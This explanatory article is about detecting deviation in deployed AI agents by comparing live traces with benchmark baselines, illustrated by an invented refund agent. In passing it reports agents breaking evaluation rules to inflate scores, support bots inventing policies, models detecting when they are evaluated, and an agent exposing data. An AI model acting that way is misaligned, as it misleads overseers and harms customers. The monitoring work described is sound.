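# Detecting Deviation in AI Agents by Comparing Their Behaviour with Use-Case Benchmarks

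## How a benchmark becomes a reference for a running agent

Benchmark-based monitoring is a way to detect when a deployed AI agent no longer behaves as it did when its operator approved it. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools that act on other systems, such as a customer database, a payment service or a mailbox. Before deploying an agent, an operator usually tests it on a use-case benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that represents the one job the agent will do. The scores help the operator decide whether to release the agent. They also record how the agent normally behaves, so the operator can keep comparing the running agent with that record while it is in service.

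Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats a test of an agent as a test of both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory handling and settings. If the operator rewrites the instructions after the test, the agent in service is therefore different from the one that was tested, even though the model hasn't changed.

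The guide outlines a benchmark task in which the agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Within ten turns, the agent should verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The company's records should then show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. A judge, which is a language model that scores another model's run, checks whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The test also logs response times and the number of turns, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A single run yields an outcome metric, which measures whether the agent did the task, and several process metrics, which measure how it did the task. Most operators will also want a constraint metric, which counts forbidden actions, such as refunds that the agent had no authority to make.

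An agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next, even on the same task, so the baseline for an approved version consists of each metric's value and its normal spread. With a few hundred test cases, the values themselves are uncertain by a few percentage points.

### An invented refund agent

The recurring example is a refund agent at an online shop, with both the agent and its numbers invented. Its operator tested it on 500 cases, 400 simple and 100 complex. The agent solved 380 of the simple cases, such as a parcel that never arrived, and 60 of the complex ones, such as a partial refund on an order where a voucher had covered half the price.

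| Metric | Kind | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate, all cases | Outcome | 88% (440 of 500) |
| Success rate, simple cases | Outcome | 95% (380 of 400) |
| Success rate, complex cases | Outcome | 60% (60 of 100) |
| Tool calls per run | Process | Median of 6 |
| Cases handed to a person | Process | 7% (35 of 500) |
| Unauthorised refunds | Constraint | None in 500 |

The agent handles 10,000 live runs a day, meaning runs that serve real customers. If the customers' requests resemble the test cases, about 1,200 of those runs will fail on an ordinary day. A failed run on its own therefore doesn't show that the agent's behaviour has changed, which makes it hard to monitor the agent by looking for failures.

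### Why the service can look healthy

Software operators have long relied on observability signals, which are measurements of a running system used to infer its condition from outside. The usual ones are uptime (whether the service responds), latency (how fast it responds) and error codes. These work well for conventional programs because their failures tend to be obvious. A traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes, whereas an agent can make a bad early decision whose consequences appear only many steps later.

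In an ordinary run, the refund agent makes six tool calls: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, fetches the refund policy, issues the refund, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket. If the customer has two recent orders and the agent picks the wrong one at the second call, the lookup still succeeds because the order exists. The payment service pays the requested amount, the confirmation goes out and the ticket closes. All six calls return HTTP 200, the web's code for a successful request, and the run takes no longer than usual. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists planning failures that return this code among the failure modes specific to agents. It also points out that older failure detectors assume a component is either healthy or not. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, restarts a component that stops responding, so it would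 not restart the refund agent, which kept responding throughout the run.

Conventional software can also be running without doing what its users expect. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common tools for collecting these signals, describes a shop that is up 100% of the time but whose "Add to Cart" button does not always add the black shoes the customer clicked on. In a conventional shop, an engineer can fix that button once. An agent chooses its steps afresh in each run, so the same mistake may appear in one run and not in the next fifty.

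The operator needs the trace to see the wrong order number. The trace is the ordered record of one run, with its inputs, model calls, tool calls, results and output. The agent's closing message is poor evidence that the task succeeded. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, and the operator has to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

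*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) is a taxonomy of failures between people and agents. In 152 of its 695 cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people. This gives some idea of how often errors go unnoticed, but a collection of known cases cannot give a rate for agents in general, and it leaves out errors that nobody ever discovered.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Only functionality monitoring would catch the wrong refund. The report lists setting performance baselines and thresholds for functionality as a gap. Participants in its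 2025 workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. A use-case benchmark can supply the baseline, but the threshold is a separate decision, which depends on distinguishing several terms that people tend to use interchangeably.

### Deviation, failure signal, incident and cause

A deviation is a difference between observed behaviour and the baseline, whether or not it does harm. An incident is an event in which the agent causes harm or breaks a requirement, whether or not anyone detects it. Either can occur without the other. However, Rao and colleagues cite a complaint that "AI incident" is a new term without a clear definition.

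Suppose the shop adds a second identity check for all refunds. The refund agent's median rises overnight from six tool calls per run to seven, and with 10,000 runs a day the change is certainly not due to chance. This is a deviation from the benchmark, but it isn't an incident, because every customer still gets the right refund.

A documented example of the opposite case comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. In April 2025 its support bot told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that no such policy existed and that a co-founder had to correct the bot in public after the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News. If the refund agent invented a policy in the same way once in a day of 10,000 runs, its success rate would drop by 0.01 percentage points. Chance alone moves the daily rate by about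 0.3 points in either direction, if runs succeed or fail independently, so the drop would be invisible. The number of tool calls would be normal, and the count of unauthorised refunds would stay at zero because the agent paid out nothing. Yet one such answer can be expensive. PYMNTS also reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812.02 Canadian dollars over a bereavement-fare policy that its chatbot had made up.

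Measuring an agent's behaviour in finer detail can still miss unsafe actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents' runs step by step, and a judge model flagged 65 unsafe actions. Of these, 54% were in steps marked correct in the reference labels, which classify each step as right or wrong, and a simple scan for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77%. The total depends on which model is the judge, so the prevalence of unsafe actions is uncertain. The result still suggests that an agent can do something unsafe in a step that looks fine as part of the task.

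A failure signal is a deviation, or a single event, that the operator has decided in advance must lead to action. The refund agent's operator might decide to suspend the agent after one unauthorised refund, but to review an extra tool call the next morning. That choice depends partly on the stakes and on how easily the action can be reversed. Deciding beforehand avoids having to argue about the response during the event. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

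None of this identifies what caused the deviation or the incident. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, describes a case where a newer model scored better than its predecessor. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared, which showed that the difference in scores, though real, came largely from the defect rather than from a more capable model.

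The same problem arises in deployment. If the refund agent's success rate falls, the model may be reasoning worse, or the payment service may be timing out. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs from their traces, uses a checklist in which reviewers consider whether the trouble was mainly one of infrastructure or connectivity before they attribute it to an agent error, such as misreading a tool's output. A comparison with the baseline can show that something changed and roughly how much, but someone still has to read traces to find out why.

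### Two ways to compare

An operator can rerun the benchmark's tasks on the live system, which makes them probe runs, or compute the benchmark's metrics on live runs.

Probe runs use the same tasks, correct answers and case mix (the proportions of easy and hard tasks and of different kinds of task) each time, so a change in the score suggests a change in the agent or the systems around it. They do not show how well the agent handles the requests customers send. The agent may even behave differently on those requests, since Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated.

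Live runs measure the agent on the work the operator cares about, but only the definitions of the metrics stay fixed. A changed number could therefore reflect a change in the agent or in the mix of cases. It is often also unclear whether a given run succeeded, because nobody wrote down the right answer in advance.

For the refund agent, probing means running some or all of the 500 test cases through the deployed agent at intervals, using dummy accounts so that no real money moves. The other method measures success, tool calls, handovers and unauthorised refunds from the traces of the day's 10,000 runs. Tool calls are easy to measure this way, since a program can count them in a customer's run exactly as it did in the test. Success is harder to measure because a live run has no predefined correct final state for a program to check against, as each test case did, so a person or a judge has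 to work out what that state would have been.

Anthropic's guide describes similar trade-offs. Automated tests are reproducible and do not affect users, but they can create "false confidence" if they do not match real usage. Production monitoring shows how people really use the agent and catches problems that synthetic tests miss. However, its signals can be noisy, it lacks ground truth for grading, and problems reach users before the team knows about them. The guide recommends using both, along with periodic human review.

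### One bad run and a worsened population

An operator may want to stop a bad run while it is happening. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's actions as they happen, flags anomalies, and either stops the run or refers it to a human overseer. Speed is most of the difficulty, because the failure must be detected while someone can still halt the run. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. They argue that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale does not yet exist.

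A list of forbidden actions is enough to catch some failures during a run, but an agent that loops or drifts away from its goal may break no rule at any step. To catch these failures, the monitor needs a baseline of normal runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors trained only on healthy runs. Small neural networks modelled the sequence of steps in those runs, and the monitors raised an alarm when a new run's accumulated departures from the pattern passed a threshold. Across 2,823 runs, they caught 71% of failures at an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. They added only microseconds per step, whereas having a second language model judge every step would have cost more than running the agent itself. The agents ran on small open models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and stronger agents may fail in ways that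 are harder to detect from the sequence of steps.

Detecting that a whole population of runs has worsened is a different task. Suppose the refund agent's success rate slips from 88% to 84%, adding 400 failures a day to the usual 1,200. Each of the 400 may look just like the failures the operator has already accepted, so inspecting runs one at a time would turn up nothing new. But chance moves the daily number of failures by only about 30, so counting one day's failures would be enough to detect the decline, provided that the scoring is accurate and the case mix has not shifted. By then that day's customers have already had their answers, and the operator can protect only the next day's.

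## Building the baseline from a use-case benchmark

An operator can detect a fall from 88% to 84% only if the 88% was accurate. The refund agent's operator got that figure by running each of the 500 test cases once. Before using it as a baseline, the operator has to know where the cases came from, what the grader (the program or judge that scores a run) accepts as a success, and how much the figure would vary between repeated tests.

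### Drawing tasks from the real job

Fullscript, a health-software company, described in a 2026 engineering post how it built a benchmark for the AI agents that write code in one of its repositories. Its engineers sorted six months of their code changes by the part of the system each one touched. They assembled 36 tasks in eight families, weighted to match that work, with extra weight for changes that could break the data formats other systems rely on. Some tasks are routine, while others, which the company calls boundary tasks, each contain a subtle trap. The three Claude models in its first comparison all did well on the routine tasks and differed mostly on the boundary tasks.

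A baseline needs both routine and hard cases. Routine cases make up most of the agent's work, but an agent that has become slightly worse will probably fail the hard cases first.

The refund agent's operator can draw cases from past support tickets in the same way. If four in five requests are simple, a random sample of 500 will contain about 400 simple cases and 100 complex ones. The operator might prefer to test 250 of each to measure the complex cases more precisely. The raw average would then be 77.5%, which is too low for the normal mix of requests. Weighting each rate by that type's share of real requests gives (0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 60%), which is 88% again.

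Each case also needs a correct answer that the agent cannot see. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote the tasks in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark that includes returns and exchanges at an online shop, so that each has only one correct final database state. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones that the agent rarely or never solved, because a task with no successes may be ambiguous. Fullscript also tests its graders. A coding task enters the benchmark only if its hidden test fails on the original code and passes once the engineers apply the known fix. The refund agent's operator can test the grader in a similar way by making the correct refund by hand in a copy of the database. The grader should pass that copy and fail an untouched one.

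### Defining the metrics

Suppose the benchmark has N tasks, the operator runs each of them n times, and c is the number of successful runs of a given task. The main outcome metric is:

success rate = (sum of c over all tasks) ÷ (N × n)

The formula leaves open what counts as a success. In τ-bench, a run succeeds if the final database is right and the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could meet both conditions while issuing a return that the customer never confirmed, which the shop's policy forbids. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group known as CHAI, is stricter. In CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a run completes its goal only if it also contains no unsafe, unauthorised or policy-violating action. Either definition can serve for a baseline if the operator keeps to it afterwards and stores a separate constraint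 metric:

violation rate = (runs with at least one forbidden action) ÷ (N × n)

An experiment with coding agents illustrates why the baseline needs a separate figure for violations. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times, for a total of 312 runs. In ten runs, the agents broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores. An operator who stored only the scores would have rated those seven runs as the best without knowing that the agents had broken the rules.

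Fullscript gives a score of zero to any code change that violates clinical safety, even if the change passes every test. This works well for choosing between agents, but an operator monitoring an agent can't tell from a zero alone whether it did something dangerous or just made no progress on the task.

Process metrics mostly need no answer key. For tool calls, tokens and response times, the operator can store the median together with a low and a high percentile, since a few looping runs would distort an average. Two others are ratios:

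handover rate = (runs handed to a person) ÷ (all runs)

cost per success = (total cost of all runs) ÷ (number of successful runs)

CHAI includes model calls, retries, tools and infrastructure in the total cost. Cost per success rises when runs become more expensive or fewer of them succeed, so the operator should also record the average cost per run to tell these causes apart.

### Consistency across repeated runs

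An agent that always fails the same 60 of 500 cases and an agent that fails each case 12% of the time both have a success rate of 88%. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read as "pass hat k"), a metric that distinguishes them. It is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each run succeeds 90% of the time, eight in a row succeed 0.9⁸ of the time, or 43%. An older metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but not a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't issue several refunds and then choose one.

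With n runs of each task, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If nine of ten runs of a case succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 84 of them avoid the failed run. The estimate of pass^3 for that case is therefore 84 ÷ 120, or 70%.

When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, it solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all of eight runs (pass^8). If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The model must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

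For the refund agent, pass^8 could lie anywhere from 36%, if every case has an 88% chance of success, to 88%, if the same 60 cases always fail. Running each case only once can't show where in that range it lies. The difference matters because an operator can route 60 known kinds of case to a person but can't do that with failures that could affect any customer. An agent could also shift from the first pattern to the second with no change in its success rate, and only repeated runs would reveal it. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ-bench family of tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate. The result is 1 for an agent that either always or never succeeds on each task, and it falls as the agent becomes less consistent.

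### How precise the baseline is

The standard error of a success rate p, measured on N cases with one run each, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). For the refund agent that is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 500), or 1.45 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points, either way.

| Metric | Baseline | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate, all cases | 88% | 85% to 91% |
| Success rate, simple cases | 95% | 93% to 97% |
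| Success rate, complex cases | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Cases handed to a person | 7% | 5% to 9% |
| Unauthorised refunds | 0% | 0% to 0.6% |

At 10,000 runs a day, the interval for all cases means between about 900 and 1,500 failures a day. Live traffic is a much larger sample than the benchmark, so most of the uncertainty in comparing the two comes from the benchmark. The figure for complex cases is especially uncertain because it is based on only 100 cases. The true rate could be 52%, so an operator who later observed 52% on real customers would have no good reason to think the agent had got worse.

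The standard error formula is unreliable when the count is zero, because it gives an uncertainty of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true rate of unauthorised refunds is r, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent runs is (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, so a clean test is still compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%. In service that could mean 60 unauthorised refunds a day. To support a claim of fewer than one a day, the operator would need about 30,000 clean runs on different cases.

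A small benchmark is far less precise. In Fullscript's first comparison, the leading model solved 22 of 36 tasks, and the same formula gives an interval of about 16 points either way. Fullscript warns that the noise in a single run was larger than the gaps between the models' scores.

### Task noise and run noise

Two different kinds of chance produce the 3 points. The operator might have drawn 500 easier or harder cases, and the agent might have done better or worse on the same 500. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise; task noise and run noise are plainer names for them. He separates them with a standard identity:

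total variance = variance between tasks of each task's average score + average variance between runs of the same task

Suppose every simple refund case has a 95% chance of success and every complex one a 60% chance. The variance between runs is then (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.60 × 0.40), or 0.086. The total variance is 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.1056, which leaves 0.0196 for the difference between tasks. Dividing the two parts by 500 and taking square roots gives a run noise of 1.3 points and a task noise of 0.6 points. The squares of these two figures add up to the square of the 1.45 points found above.

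Published measurements of run noise are similar in size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent must write a fix that passes hidden tests. They ran each of 12 configurations ten times on the full set, for 60,000 runs in total. The standard deviation between identical passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. In one such case, two runs matched for 93 tokens before their wording diverged slightly. The two runs then made different searches, and only one fixed the bug.

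Scores can vary much more between runs on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

When the operator reruns the same 500 cases, only run noise matters. A voucher case that the agent fails nearly every time lowers the baseline and the new score by about the same amount, so it barely affects the difference between them. Wang gives an example of two models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. If the models were tested on separate sets of problems, their scores would have to differ by 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. In another comparison, of two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified,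 task noise was only about a sixth of run noise. The approved agent and the same agent a month later are probably at least as alike as those two models.

Live customers bring cases that were not among the 500, so a comparison with live traffic contains both run noise and task noise. Repeating the same cases reduces only the run noise. With five runs per case, the refund agent's run noise falls from 1.3 points to 0.6, but its task noise stays at 0.6. The interval narrows from about 3 points either way to 1.7, and no number of repeats would bring it below 1.2. Likewise, 2,500 runs without an unauthorised refund, five per case, would not show that the rate for customers in general is below 3 ÷ 2,500, because the 500 cases might not include some rare kind of request that triggers one.

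The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in its guidance on AI evaluation, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which also offers methods for splitting a score's variance into its sources. As ExecutiveGov summarises it, the paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is estimated performance on the wider population of similar questions. The refund agent's operator needs benchmark accuracy for reruns of the benchmark and generalized accuracy for live traffic.

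The number of passes needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an agent with a typical run noise of 1.5 points needs about 9 passes on each side of the comparison to detect a 2-point change reliably, and 36 for a 1-point change. By the same calculation, the refund agent needs about 7 passes on each side to detect a 2-point change, which means 3,500 runs before release and another 3,500 for each comparison.

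### Recording the version

The operator has to store the approved version's configuration with the numbers. The record should cover:

- the model's exact name, its provider, its settings and the dates of the runs;
- the harness, including the full text of the instructions;
- the tools and the business rules in force, such as the refund limit;
- the grader, including the judge's model and instructions if there is one;
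- the list of tasks and the score of every run, so that anyone can recompute the metrics.

A change in any of these can move the score. When Fullscript kept the model fixed and swapped the harness, the number of solved tasks rose from 18 to 22 out of 36, though with one run per task some of that gap may be chance. The effect on cost can be far larger. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run through one harness and $1.86 through another, mainly because the provider could reuse previously processed text with the first but rarely with the second. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. Scores from January and March may therefore differ even if the model is the same.

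The operator cannot see all of the system. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agents' versions and model names, but the company hosting a model can change the build, load or routing behind that name at any time. They conclude that no team using a hosted model can hold these constant. The operator can at least run the baseline over several days, so that the stored spread includes some of this variation.

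### Faulty tasks

Repeating the test does not correct for faulty tasks. OpenAI's audits of two well-known coding benchmarks suggest that such tasks can be common even in sets that experts have already checked. SWE-bench Verified came from a clean-up in which three engineers reviewed every candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 and found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

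OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, because the problems were public and had entered the training data. It recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter first flagged 286 as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the total), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered it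 the main fault in 4.1%.

A private benchmark built from a shop's own tickets is much less likely to be in a model's training data, but its tasks can be just as faulty. Faulty tasks mainly harm monitoring by making it less sensitive. A case that no correct answer can pass, or that almost any answer passes, gives the same result before and after a real decline. If 30% of the refund agent's cases were insensitive in this way, a 4-point fall on the sound cases would appear as a fall of only 2.8 points overall. The easiest check is to read the traces of cases that always fail and some of those that always pass.

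### Graders that pass work users would reject

A test can also work as designed and still measure something other than what users want. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined this in March 2026 with four active maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a project. The four reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Almost all the changes they saw had passed the automated tests, and METR counted changes that had failed the tests as rejected.

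Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. This correction reduced the average gap between the automated test scores and the lower acceptance rates from 34.9 points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not solving the problem.

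The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind those of late 2026, and unlike human developers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback. The size of the gap may not carry over to current agents, and certainly not to refunds. But the same problem could easily occur at the shop, where a grader that checks the amount paid and the ticket's status would pass a run in which the agent sent the customer a rude or baffling message.

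The baseline would still be good for detecting change if the gap between the grader and the users stayed constant, but that gap probably shifts when the model changes. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the automated tests did not measure. After such a switch, the refund agent could keep its 88% while customers became less satisfied. To guard against this, the operator can have staff review a sample of the passed cases, mixed with cases handled by experienced employees, and store the acceptance rates in the baseline.

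### When to renew the baseline

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to build baselines from live operation by collecting two to four weeks of metrics for each agent, including how often it chooses each tool, how often it hands over a case and how many tasks it completes. It recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. A companion page, *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems*, warns that a baseline that is never refreshed produces false alarms as the agent's work legitimately changes.

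CHAI's framework lists scores from the research literature beside each metric but calls them reference points, "not universal pass/fail cut points". It advises organisations to calibrate their thresholds to a local baseline and to revisit them as the intensity of use and the case mix change. The scores listed for goal completion include an average of 88.8% from a simulated experiment and a figure below 50% for GPT-4o on τ-bench. The refund agent's 88% would look ordinary beside the first and excellent beside the second, and neither comparison would show whether the agent had changed.

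Both organisations want a local baseline. Two to four weeks of live metrics show the range of tool calls that real requests require, but not whether the agent handled those requests correctly. If the agent had, since its first day, been picking the wrong order for customers with two recent purchases, that error would be part of the normal pattern. The refund agent's operator would therefore do best to take the baseline for success and violations from the benchmark, and to use the first few weeks of live runs to check the case mix and reset the normal range of the process metrics. If the baseline updates automatically, a slow decline can also become part of it, so a person should approve each update.

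Some events require renewing the baseline regardless of the schedule, including an approved change to the model, harness, tools or grader, the discovery of faulty tasks, and a lasting change in what customers ask for. The shop's second identity check, which added a tool call, is one such event. An unexplained fall in the success rate should not trigger a renewal, because the new baseline would record the fault as normal.

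At each renewal, the operator should keep the old record and, if the old version is still available, run both versions on the same cases in the same week. Small losses can otherwise add up unnoticed. Five updates that each lower the score by one point would be hard to distinguish from noise individually, but together they would take the refund agent from 88% to 83%. The operator could detect this decline by comparing every new version with the first approved one as well as the previous one.

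## Recording and scoring what the agent does in service

To compare live runs with the baseline, the operator has to compute the same metrics for those runs, and can use only what the agent and the shop's other systems recorded.

### What each metric requires

| Metric | What the trace must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Success rate | The customer's messages, the agent's replies, and the order, payment and ticket records before and after the run |
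| Success rate by type of case | Details that separate simple from complex cases, such as whether a voucher paid for part of the order |
| Tool calls per run | Every call, with an identifier that links it to its run |
| Cases handed to a person | The handover and the agent's reason for it |
| Unauthorised refunds | The amount, the result of the identity check, the refund limit in force and any approval by staff |
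| Cost per success | The tokens used in each model call, the price per token and any tool fees |

Every trace also needs the model and harness versions, so that the operator can separate runs from before and after a change. The counting rules have to match the benchmark's. If the live count of tool calls includes automatic retries and the benchmark's count did not, the live figure will be higher even if the agent behaves identically. One baseline metric, pass^k, has no live equivalent, because each customer's request arrives only once.

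The before-and-after records take some planning. *Agent System Operations* (2026) recommends adding checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state, to the usual logs and traces. A coding agent produces these as it works, since each revision of the code is a checkpoint. The shop would have to save its own, because the customer may place another order or an employee may correct the payment before anyone reviews the refund.

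Determining whether a refund was authorised requires information from outside the run. A trace might show that the agent refunded $140 and that the payment service accepted it, but whether the agent had authority depends on the refund limit that day and on whether an employee had approved an exception. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority and policy behind it, the person responsible, and a procedure for challenging it. It also warns against logging everything, since an exhaustive trace can contain more data about workers and users than a dispute requires.

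### One refund, call by call

Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle arrived broken. She has two recent orders, number 1041 for a $38 kettle and number 1057 for a $45 toaster. The agent makes its usual six tool calls, and the trace records what it sent to each tool and what the tool returned.

| Tool call | Sent | Returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify customer | Email address and postcode | Match, with orders 1041 and 1057 |
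| Look up order | 1057 | Toaster, $45, delivered |
| Fetch refund policy | "Damaged on arrival" | Full refund, up to $100 |
| Issue refund | Order 1057, $45 | Accepted |
| Send confirmation | "We have refunded $45 for your order" | Sent |
| Close ticket | Ticket number | Closed |

The trace also holds seven model calls, one before each tool call to choose it and one at the end to finish the run. For each model call, it records the model's name, the input and output text, and the number of tokens.

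Comparing the customer's message with the second row shows the mistake. The run would look perfect if the trace contained only each tool's name and running time, which is enough to count tool calls.

Finding out why the agent chose 1057 requires a more detailed log. The model may have misread the list of orders, or the agent may have relied on a stored note from an earlier conversation about the toaster. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around models, includes reads and writes of the agent's memory among the events to log, along with links from each action to whatever prompted it. Without those links, an error can be hard to trace to its source. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System*, an agent reads an outdated memory record at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18.

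### A common format

Operators can store all this in any format, as long as the program that computes the metrics can find each item. If one framework (a software kit for building agents) labels a figure "prompt tokens" and another labels it "input tokens", an operator who changes frameworks may lose the metric or miscount it.

OpenTelemetry represents each step as a span, which has a start time, an end time, labelled values and a link to its parent step. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for those values. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, describes spans for a whole agent run, each model call and each tool call. The refund above would have one span for the run, with spans for the 13 model and tool calls nested beneath it.

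The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes an effort to agree on one convention for frameworks such as CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph, while letting each add its own fields. According to Digital Applied's *AI Agent Observability* (2026), a guide from a marketing agency, version 1.41 of the generative AI conventions was not yet stable on 27 May 2026 and still had "Development" status. A later version could rename a field, and a program looking for the old name might report zero tool calls. The operator should store the version of the conventions with the baseline and check the metrics after every upgrade.

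Records in a standard format can also leave out necessary information. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that OpenTelemetry spans do not capture how fresh a memory record is or where a piece of reasoning came from. The shop itself would have to add the date of the note about the toaster.

### Records that frameworks leave out

In its 2026 report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI finds that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need to monitor agents. An operator who chooses a framework for its features may therefore discover after deployment that some baseline metrics cannot be measured on the live agent.

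*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) documents such a case on Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, and lists eight gaps in what operators can observe. The three it rates as most severe are that Agentverse provides no trace compatible with OpenTelemetry, does not record tokens or computing cost for each agent, and does not stream logs, so an operator has to keep requesting the log to see new entries. Agentverse also keeps logs only for a rolling period. If the refund agent ran there, its operator could not calculate the cost per success, and would have to copy the logs elsewhere to compare this month with the month of approval.

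Frameworks can also hide the steps inside a run. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes measuring how varied an agent's actions and tool choices are, and notes that an operator can compute only some of these measures if the framework does not expose intermediate steps or tool calls. *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4*, by Real Story Group, a firm that evaluates business software, found that LangSmith, CrewAI's logging and several other tracing tools were all built for developers and offered much less to the compliance and finance staff who also need to trust the results.

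A complete record may be too expensive to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank using agents to take on new clients would find it impractical to retain every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and that other companies hold some of the data and don't share it. Conventional systems save money by keeping only a sample of traces. The *OTel Report 2026* (2026), by the cyber-risk software company Kovrr, cites Google's tracing system Dapper, which kept one trace in 1,024. Kovrr considers that ample for finding a slowdown, which will recur in later samples, but useless as a record of who authorised a particular action.

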